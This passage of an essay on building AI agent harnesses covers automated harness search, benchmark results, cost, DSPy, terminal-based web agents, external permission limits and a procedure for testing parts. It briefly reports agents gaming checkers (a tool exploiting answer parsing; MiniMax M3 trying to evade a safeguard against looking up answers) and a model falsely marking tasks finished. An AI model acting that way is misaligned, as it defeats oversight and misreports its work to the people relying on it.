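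They ran the search on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best harness, and tested it on the remaining 34. The score rose by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, stayed the same with GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The average score was 63.2% before and after. With only 34 tasks, the test could have missed a real gain of a few points, but the results show no sign of a gain as large as the one on Terminal-Bench 2.

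Wang and colleagues also compared the search with a simpler use of the same budget. On the full set of tasks, with no tests to consult, the starting harness scored 68.2% and the harness from the search scored 67.4%. Running the starting harness five times on each task and letting the model pick the best result scored 72.3%. A company would pay for those five attempts on every future task but for a better harness only once, which is an advantage only if the harness helps with future tasks.

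ReCreate did find gains on unseen tasks, perhaps because it started with a weaker model. Wang's group suggests that current models need only a shell for most of the Terminal-Bench tasks they can do. If so, a search for useful structure would find little to add.

They got much better results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, where they let the model rewrite its harness while playing. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5, compared with 43.3 in a fixed version of the same harness, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38.2, up from 21.1. The models wrote tools for comparing successive screens and recording how one state of a game leads to another. In Rodionov's experiment, a person had designed the special structure for these games. However, the budget limited the number of moves in a game, not the amount of inference, so the models that rewrote their harnesses may have used more inference. And since each harness was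 for one game, the result doesn't show that it would help with the next game.

### Why did office work resist?

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang et al., 2026) tested whether models could design one harness for three kinds of work. In the main experiment, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did the tasks, and the starting harness gave it only a shell and a command for finishing. Nine models tried to improve that harness in separate runs. Each could evaluate its harness up to 20 times on 160 practice tasks, and the researchers then scored the final version on 448 others. They compared these harnesses with three that people had built, one for each kind of work.

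| Harness | Search | Office work | General tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Designed by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| Designed by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Built by people | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

Most of GPT-5.6 Sol's overall gain of 16.6 points came from search, and the starting harness had no tool for searching the web. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote one, along with a program that removes clutter from web pages. Both additions are general structure, and most developers would start with them. On the general tasks, its harness beat the human design by two tasks out of 64. The benchmark also favours large gains, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses had tended to score higher in earlier trials.

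On office work, no optimizer matched the human design. Huang's group suspects that the necessary workflows are too specialised to discover easily. GPT-5.6 Sol did write some detailed workflows. For one set of office tasks, its harness recorded the file, page and spreadsheet cell behind each piece of evidence and recalculated the important figures. For another, it made the agent reopen each finished document and check how it would look to a reader. Despite these sensible steps, the office score rose by only 3.2 points.

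There may have been less to find in office work, where the human design added only 5.5 points, compared with 35 on search. The result also depended on which model did the work. With the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, two optimizers raised the office score from 14.2 to 33.0 and 34.0. With GLM-5.2, which had a slightly higher starting score than DeepSeek, the same two raised it by about 5 points. With DeepSeek, one gained less than a point and the other lost a little. So optimizers can improve results on office work, and the disappointing result in the table is partly due to the use of DeepSeek.

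Scoring is another likely difficulty. A search question has a short answer that is right or wrong, whereas a language model had to grade the office work against lists of criteria. *EvoCowork* (2026), a benchmark of 240 office tasks, notes that a report can disagree with its own spreadsheet, and that a cell can hold the right number without the formula the customer asked for. If the grader misses such a fault, the optimizer gets no signal to fix it. *EvoCowork* checks the files themselves. It found that improvements on one type of file didn't automatically carry over to jobs that combine several, so an agent might learn to make better spreadsheets and better reports that still contradict each other.

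Huang's group didn't test these explanations separately and ran each search only once. Identical copies of one harness scored up to 2.2 points apart overall on the practice tasks, so chance could account for some of the smaller differences on office work.

### The cost and the goal

A search can be expensive. In Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol's own calls cost more than $500 per run. GLM-5.2 reached an overall score of 43.5 for under $40, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 39.1 for less than a dollar. These figures exclude the cost of running the model that did the tasks and the model that graded them. Twenty evaluations of 160 tasks, with some tasks run three times, come to 4,480 task runs.

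*Task-CoEvolve* (2026) notes that when each task takes tens of minutes, scoring candidate harnesses can use more resources than everything else. It therefore tests them on a changing selection of tasks, favoring those that distinguish good harnesses from bad ones. *AutoSaddler* (2026) reports its best result on another benchmark after 147 task runs, compared with 1,400 for an earlier method, *Meta-Harness*.

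If computation keeps getting cheaper, these costs will matter less, and a company could buy a longer search without hiring anyone. When Huang and colleagues doubled the time limit from 24 to 48 hours and allowed correspondingly more evaluations, the final harness improved for both optimizers they tested. Sutton looks for this behaviour in a general method, but tests of two models at three budgets are limited evidence.

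Some optimizers also wasted their budgets. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 on the practice tasks, then made changes that lowered the score, attributed the drop mostly to chance, and submitted a version that scored 45.4. A developer can prevent this with a few lines of code that restore the best-scoring version.

People also have to decide what the search is for. Weng writes that these methods work well when a program can score the result and badly when judgement is slow or ambiguous. Even a clear score can be misleading. In one round of the HarnessX search, a new tool raised Claude Sonnet's GAIA score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but some of the newly solved tasks passed only because the tool exploited how the checker read answers. In Evo-Bench, MiniMax M3 tried to evade the safeguard against looking up benchmark answers, and the researchers set the affected scores to zero. Weng recommends preventing the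 optimizer from editing the scoring and the permissions, and having people review the important decisions.

A search could probably find a good order for the checks in an agent that reconciles invoices. It could also find how large a price difference the company accepts, if the practice set included invoices just above and just below the limit, each with the correct decision. But somebody at the company would have made those decisions, so the search would be recovering a fact that people had put into the practice set.

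## What structure is worth building now?

A company that wants its invoices checked this year has to build something before it knows what next year's models will need. It should expect to throw away any part that supplies what a more capable model could work out on its own.

### Applying the question to the five kinds

Applications still need private facts, such as the price difference that a company accepts, but a stronger model may need less help finding them. Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested agents on a small software project with its own house rules, such as a rule that code may read the current time only through the project's clock module. Claude Haiku 4.5 often broke the rules, and a set of short notes about them raised its success rate on new tasks by 66.7 points. The same notes raised the rate of the stronger Claude Sonnet 5 by only 5.6 points, because it already followed most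 of the rules. Sonnet can't have known the rules from training, since Giampieri built the project for the experiment, so someone still had to write them down. Sonnet presumably read them in the project's contribution guide or imitated the surrounding code.

Tools divide in a similar way. An agent can't post an invoice without access to the accounts, however capable it is. But it may well manage without a special function that finds the order behind an invoice, because it can write the database query itself. *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* describes a browser harness of about 600 lines in which an agent that lacks a function for uploading a file writes one and carries on. Access to a system is therefore a safer investment than a convenient wrapper around it.

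Prescribed procedure is the kind of structure that better models are most likely to make obsolete, because general ability includes choosing how to do a job. Some procedures are requirements, though. One test is whether breaking the rule would matter even if the result were correct. If an agent is told to check the goods receipt before the tax, but reverses the order and still finds every discrepancy, nobody loses anything. If it pays a supplier and gets approval afterwards, an auditor will object even if the company owed the money. The approval rule limits what the agent may do, so it still applies however good the model is.

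In *Artisanal shims for the bitter lesson age*, the engineer Atharva Raykar makes another exception for small jobs, such as sorting items into categories or linking records of the same address. These jobs leave the model little to plan, so a fixed step can stay in place indefinitely.

A check consists of a definition of success and the work of testing for it. Models are doing more of the testing, but somebody still has to specify what the customer wants, such as whether they would rather have a complete report late or a partial one on time.

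Limits depend on authority, and a model doesn't gain the right to spend a company's money by becoming more intelligent. Raykar adds that better training won't handle retries and reliable execution. If a server crashes after approving a payment but before recording it, the model isn't running and can't help, so ordinary software has to keep the payment from going out twice.

### Khattab's rule

In the conference talk *Engineering AI Systems That Endure the Bitter Lesson*, Omar Khattab (2025) gives a more general reason why some structure should last. He says Sutton's essay is about maximising intelligence, which he describes as the ability to work things out quickly in a new environment, but developers build software for a different purpose. The world already has eight billion people with general intelligence, and they still want software because they want reliable, controllable systems that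 they can reason about. Engineers get such systems by removing discretion in carefully chosen places and leaving it alone elsewhere.

On this view, search and learning are still the right methods, but somebody has to decide what to search for and what the system should learn to do well. Khattab thinks developers should make those decisions but not work out the details of the search and learning.

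He connects the Bitter Lesson with the computer scientist Donald Knuth's warning that premature optimisation is the root of all evil. His example is an obscure piece of code that calculates a square root by shifting the bits of a number, a trick suited to one old kind of machine. The code would give wrong answers on a machine that stores numbers differently, and would probably be slower than the built-in instruction on a newer one. The programmer should have asked for a square root and let the machine find the best method.

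Khattab's rule is that hand-engineering is premature when it happens at a lower level of abstraction than the developer can justify. A developer should start at the highest level available and go lower only after showing that the higher level isn't good enough. For invoices, the highest level might be an instruction to list every discrepancy between three documents. A level down, the developer specifies the order of the comparisons. Below that, the developer adds a phrase in capital letters because last year's model skipped lines without it. Like Chung's rule, this one leads to different decisions at different times, because a better model makes the lower levels harder to justify.

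Khattab complains that long prompts mix all these levels together. A typical prompt contains the definition of the task, wording that one model happened to respond to, a method such as reasoning step by step, and instructions about the output format. A year later, nobody can tell which sentences are requirements and which are leftovers from an old experiment. He recommends dividing the specification into three forms instead:

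- Natural language explains what the task means, where nothing more precise would do.
- Evaluations express the standard that a developer has in mind when repeatedly adjusting a prompt. They can't replace the explanation, because inferring a task from examples is harder than following an instruction.
- Code provides the tools, keeps private information out of the wrong places and fixes whatever order of steps is essential.

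DSPy, a programming framework that Khattab and his collaborators develop, keeps these apart from the model. Its central concept is the signature, which states a task's inputs and outputs. A signature for the invoice task could look like this:

```python
class MatchInvoice(dspy.Signature):
    """List every difference that exceeds the price tolerance."""

    invoice: str = dspy.InputField()
    purchase_order: str = dspy.InputField()
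    goods_receipt: str = dspy.InputField()
    price_tolerance: float = dspy.InputField()
    discrepancies: list[str] = dspy.OutputField()
```

The signature doesn't name a model, specify how it should reason or describe a file format. The developer passes the signature to a module, which determines whether the model answers directly, reasons first or works as an agent with tools. An adapter turns the signature into a prompt for the chosen model and parses the reply. An optimizer can try different instructions and worked examples, and keep those that score best on the company's evaluation set. When a new model comes out, the company can change the model, the module or the optimised wording without redefining the task. The signature doesn't guarantee a correct answer, so the company still needs the evaluation and any limits on payments.

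Khattab presents no measurements in the talk, and he has an interest in DSPy's success. His main evidence is that the core ideas of DSPy and of ColBERT, a search system he also built, have survived several generations of models. That is encouraging, but he picked two projects that lasted. He also shows a diagram of a 2006 question-answering system, with separate parts for analysing the question and choosing a search strategy, and says it looks like a modern multi-agent framework. He concludes that the design was sound and only its implementation went out of date. But developers have since removed many such parts from the modern systems, so the design may have been temporary too.

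The word "essential" is the hardest part of the rule to apply. Khattab wants code to determine how steps fit together, partly because he considers LLMs "horrible" at composing functions. A model that can program can get around this weakness by writing the code that joins the steps.

### Webwright's terminal

Microsoft's *Webwright* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) uses this ability to replace the controls that developers usually build for web agents. Most such agents look at a page, choose a click or a keystroke, and look again. Webwright instead gives the model a terminal, where it writes programs that operate a browser. One program can fill in a whole form or try a series of dates. The model chooses when to take screenshots, and it can open a fresh browser when something goes wrong. The harness has about 1,000 lines of code.

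With GPT-5.4, Webwright completed 86.7% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a test on 136 live websites, at an average cost of $2.37. On Odysseys, a set of 200 long tasks that often involve several sites, it completed 60.1%. GPT-5.4 completed 33.5% of the Odysseys tasks when it worked from screenshots, and the best earlier result for any model was 44.5%.

The team still had to add two general parts to the harness. The model often marked its work as finished when it wasn't, so the harness makes it rerun its final program in an empty folder and check the logs and screenshots before it can stop. The harness also summarises the record every 20 steps, because long programming sessions exceeded the model's context limit.

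Webwright can also save a finished program as a tool with adjustable inputs. Given such tools, the small model Qwen3.5-9B could choose the right one and complete tasks on the same websites. So the strong model needed no website-specific structure, but it produced some for a weaker model to use. Someone has to notice when a website change breaks a saved program.

*CUAWright* (Lu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to desktop programs. The table compares results from its terminal harness with published or earlier results for the same models in screen-based harnesses. Brackets show the cost per task where it is available for both harnesses.

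| Test | Model | Screen-based harness | Terminal harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 88.1% |
| Odysseys | GPT-5.4 | 33.5% | 77.5% |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | GPT-5.5 | 47.5% ($16.10) | 63.2% ($10.10) |
| OSWorld 2.0, partial credit | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% ($13.90) | 67.9% ($4.40) |

On the desktop tasks of OSWorld 2.0, the terminal's advantage was three times as large for GPT-5.5 as for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol fully completed 27.6% of the tasks with the terminal and 27.3% without it, so for Sol the terminal mainly saved money. Part of that saving came from a price cut, but at the old price a task would still have cost only $5.70. The terminal's smaller advantage for the stronger model doesn't fit the pattern in Freehand, where fixed structure did more harm to stronger models.

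The claim in Webwright's subtitle, "A terminal is all you need", also needs some qualification. On 75 of the 105 desktop tasks, Sol used the terminal at least partly to send mouse movements or keystrokes. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) gave coding agents both a shell and ready-made browser tools, and every agent relied heavily on the browser tools. Frequent use doesn't show how much a tool helps, but it is a reason to test before removing it.

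Lu and colleagues also tried adding two helpers, one to plan each task and write criteria for success, and another to check the result against them. The score didn't improve with either model, and the median number of turns with Sol rose from 101 to 151. Sol already checked its own work, and the planner often wrote inaccurate criteria. This suggests that it is easier to get a model to check its work than to state clearly what counts as success.

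### Enforcing limits outside the model

An agent with a terminal can also do more damage than one that can only click. Lu and colleagues warn that direct changes to files and settings may be impossible to reverse. They leave permissions and automatic recovery to future work.

In November 2026 Red Hat published an article by Mark Vaykhansky and Uri Shaket with the same main title as Osmani's essay, *Agent Harness Engineering*. Vaykhansky and Shaket separate what a model can do from what the organisation allows. Abilities move into the model as it improves, but the surrounding infrastructure has to enforce permissions, isolation and policy. They write in the subtitle that better models need stronger harnesses, which makes sense because a more capable agent can do more with any access it has, including access it shouldn't have.

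Red Hat wants each agent to have exactly the access it needs, with a record of every action. A central department sets the minimum restrictions, and teams can add to them. For invoices, this could mean that the agent's login lets it read purchase orders but not change them, and that the accounting system itself refuses to post an invoice that fails the match. Red Hat sells software for this, but the argument doesn't depend on whose software a company uses.

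*Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* agrees that read-only access belongs in a tool's settings, not in the prompt. But it warns that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually find a gap in any set of outside restrictions, and that a list of permitted tools can be out of date within days. It considers training models to behave well more promising. These limits are a good reason to combine training with outside restrictions. The restrictions are still useful because a company can read and test an access rule, but has no comparable way to inspect what a model has learned.

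Limits also take up people's time. If every payment over $50 needs approval, the person responsible will soon approve payments without looking. McAteer predicts that the part of the harness that remains will serve human attention. Companies can usefully start choosing now which decisions deserve a person's attention.

### Gans's bridge

It is less clear that checks will stay worthwhile, because a check on a model that never makes mistakes would find nothing. But *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect some mistakes in unexpected places even as models improve.

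Gans compares a model's knowledge to a bridge. Each pylon is a question that the model can answer, and between pylons it has to guess from the nearest answers, so long spans are less safe. Suppose the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long ones. The average span under that person's feet is therefore:

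0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres

A benchmark that counts each span once makes the bridge look safer than its users find it. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres and halves the risk, but the longer spans still make up 80% of the crossing. In Gans's terms, scaling improves the level of reliability without changing its shape.

The argument is about unevenness, so errors could still become very rare. In the main version of the model, Gans also assumes that new knowledge arrives at random places, and the lasting unevenness partly follows from that assumption. AI companies try to find the long spans and collect training data for them. Gans allows for this, and calculates that perfectly even spacing would halve the average error for the same amount of knowledge.

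The model also puts a value on knowing where the weak spots are, so that a user can avoid them or ask a person for help. The value depends on a ratio:

*R* = error that the user can tolerate ÷ average error

By Gans's formula, this knowledge is worth about 0.34 when *R* is 1 and only about 0.01 when *R* is 3, on a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1 and doing without the AI is worth 0. So if a model's errors fall to a third while the job stays the same, warnings about weak spots lose nearly all their value, as the Bitter Lesson would suggest. But if the company then gives the model work that tolerates only a third as much error, *R* doesn't change and the warnings are as valuable as before. A check on routine invoices may become a waste of money just as the company starts to need one for large contracts.

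An article on the economics site Econlib connects Gans's model with Sutton's essay, which Gans neither cites nor disputes. The article concludes that businesses should pay for human oversight and tests in their own field instead of trusting benchmark scores. That follows when mistakes are expensive compared with the AI's average error, but Gans's formula implies that it doesn't follow for every task.

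There is some evidence that reliability has improved more slowly than ability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on two benchmarks. Their measures included whether an agent gives the same result twice, handles a rephrased request and reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Across 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved greatly, but reliability by these measures improved only slightly.

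Part of this comes from how Rabanser and colleagues define consistency. If an agent passes a task in a fraction *p* of its attempts, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always fails scores 1, and one that passes 80% of the time scores 0.36. A better model can therefore score lower on consistency because it sometimes passes tasks its predecessor always failed. The study dates from February 2026, so it doesn't cover the latest models. It is still a good reason, when an agent's average score rises, to look at how the agent fails before removing a check.

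### Does a part pay for itself in time?

A part that will soon be obsolete can be worth building if it earns back its cost first. In this invented example, a company spends $20,000 on structure that raises an agent's success rate from 70% to 82%. The agent handles 10,000 tasks a month, so the structure produces 1,200 more successes a month. Maintenance costs $400 a month. After six months, a new model makes the structure redundant.

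| | Each success worth $2 | Each success worth $6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of extra successes per month | $2,400 | $7,200 |
| Value after upkeep | $2,000 | $6,800 |
| Time needed to recover $20,000 | 10 months | About 3 months |
| Result after six months | Loss of $8,000 | Gain of $20,800 |

The company would break even in six months if each success were worth about $3.11. If each success were worth $2 and the structure added ten cents of inference to each task, or $1,000 a month, the company would need 20 months to recover its money.

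The example assumes the company switches to the new model. Suppose instead that the new model achieves 82% without the structure but costs 30 cents more per task than the old one. The company can then keep the old model and its structure, and save $3,000 a month on inference, or $2,600 after upkeep. Over another six months it would save $15,600, which turns the $8,000 loss into a $7,600 gain. The saving would disappear if the price difference fell to four cents a task, because upkeep costs that much.

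The result also depends on how much the chosen model gains from a harness. If a company runs 10,000 tasks a month and each success is worth $2, the 9.8 points that GPT-6 Luna gained from its own harness in the data that micjm analysed would be worth $1,960 a month. The 0.4 points that Claude Fable 5.2 gained would be worth $80, less than the upkeep would cost. So a company that chooses a cheap model for a large volume of routine work may be right to build a harness that wouldn't be worth building for the best model. It should measure the gain with the model it will use, however, because some weak models can't make use of a harness at all.

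### Adding and removing parts

The following procedure lets a company benefit from structure without becoming stuck with it:

1. Start with a minimal harness, the private facts and the necessary limits.
2. Collect test tasks from real work, with a statement of what counts as success, and keep some of them aside.
3. Find the most common failure, make one change that deals with it, and run the tests several times with and without the change.
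4. Keep the change only if the improvement is larger than chance would explain and worth its cost.
5. Record the assumption about the model that made the change necessary.
6. When a new model comes out, remove the parts one at a time and test again.

Limits on what an agent can do belong in the first version because ordinary tests are unlikely to show that they are needed. An agent may handle a thousand test invoices without ever trying to pay the wrong supplier. Leaving out other structure at first makes the results easier to interpret. *Agentic Harness Engineering* began its automatic search with a single shell tool because a harness already fitted to the benchmark would have made it unclear where later gains came from.

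Giampieri's program gives an idea of how strict the fourth step should be. It first tries a new instruction twice on the tasks the instruction should help with. If that goes well, it runs every task three times with the instruction and three times without. It keeps the instruction if the agent used it at least once and won at least two more runs than it lost on the tasks where the instruction appeared. The agent must also still pass every run of any task it always passed before, though the program repeats the test before rejecting an instruction over one bad run. These precautions are necessary because two measurements of the same harness differed by 3.3 points.

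The record in the fifth step can be as short as a note that a developer added a reminder to compare every line because a particular model skipped lines on 14 of 100 invoices. The next developer then knows what to test. Floridi (2026), in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, proposes a standard record of which model ran in which version of the harness, since the same model's reported scores can differ several-fold between harnesses. *Agentic Harness Engineering* also saves each change separately, so that a developer can undo one without affecting the rest.

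Retesting after a model upgrade is worth the trouble. When Giampieri moved one harness from Haiku to Sonnet, the program flagged two of the harness's four instructions as removable. A company that tests ten parts on 100 tasks, running each task three times with each part and three times without it, needs 6,000 runs. At ten cents a run, this costs $600, as much as six weeks of upkeep in the example above.

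A developer who tests a removal only on the tasks used for development can end up deleting a useful check. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) reports removals from harnesses around two small models. With the smaller model, removing a final check before the agent could stop made no difference on the development tasks. On tasks kept aside, it lowered the score by 0.077 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of tasks on which the agent delivered a result fell from 88% to 73%.

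Parts of a harness can also depend on each other. With the larger model, removing a file of lessons from earlier work lowered the score on held-out tasks by 0.076, and removing a ledger and the controls that used it lowered the score by 0.145. These losses add up to 0.221, but removing both parts together lowered the score by only 0.092. Adding the separate losses therefore overstated the parts' combined value, and a developer who suspects that parts depend on each other should also test removing them together.

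Giampieri's program isn't reliable yet. It gave the expected result for six of the eight instructions it evaluated for removal, but for only two of the four that Giampieri had planted as a test. It never deletes an instruction that the agent had no occasion to use, which avoids an easy mistake. Removing the procedure for a tax adjustment that comes up twice a year won't affect the results if no invoice in the test set needs that adjustment, so the company should add one before deciding whether the new model can handle it without the procedure.
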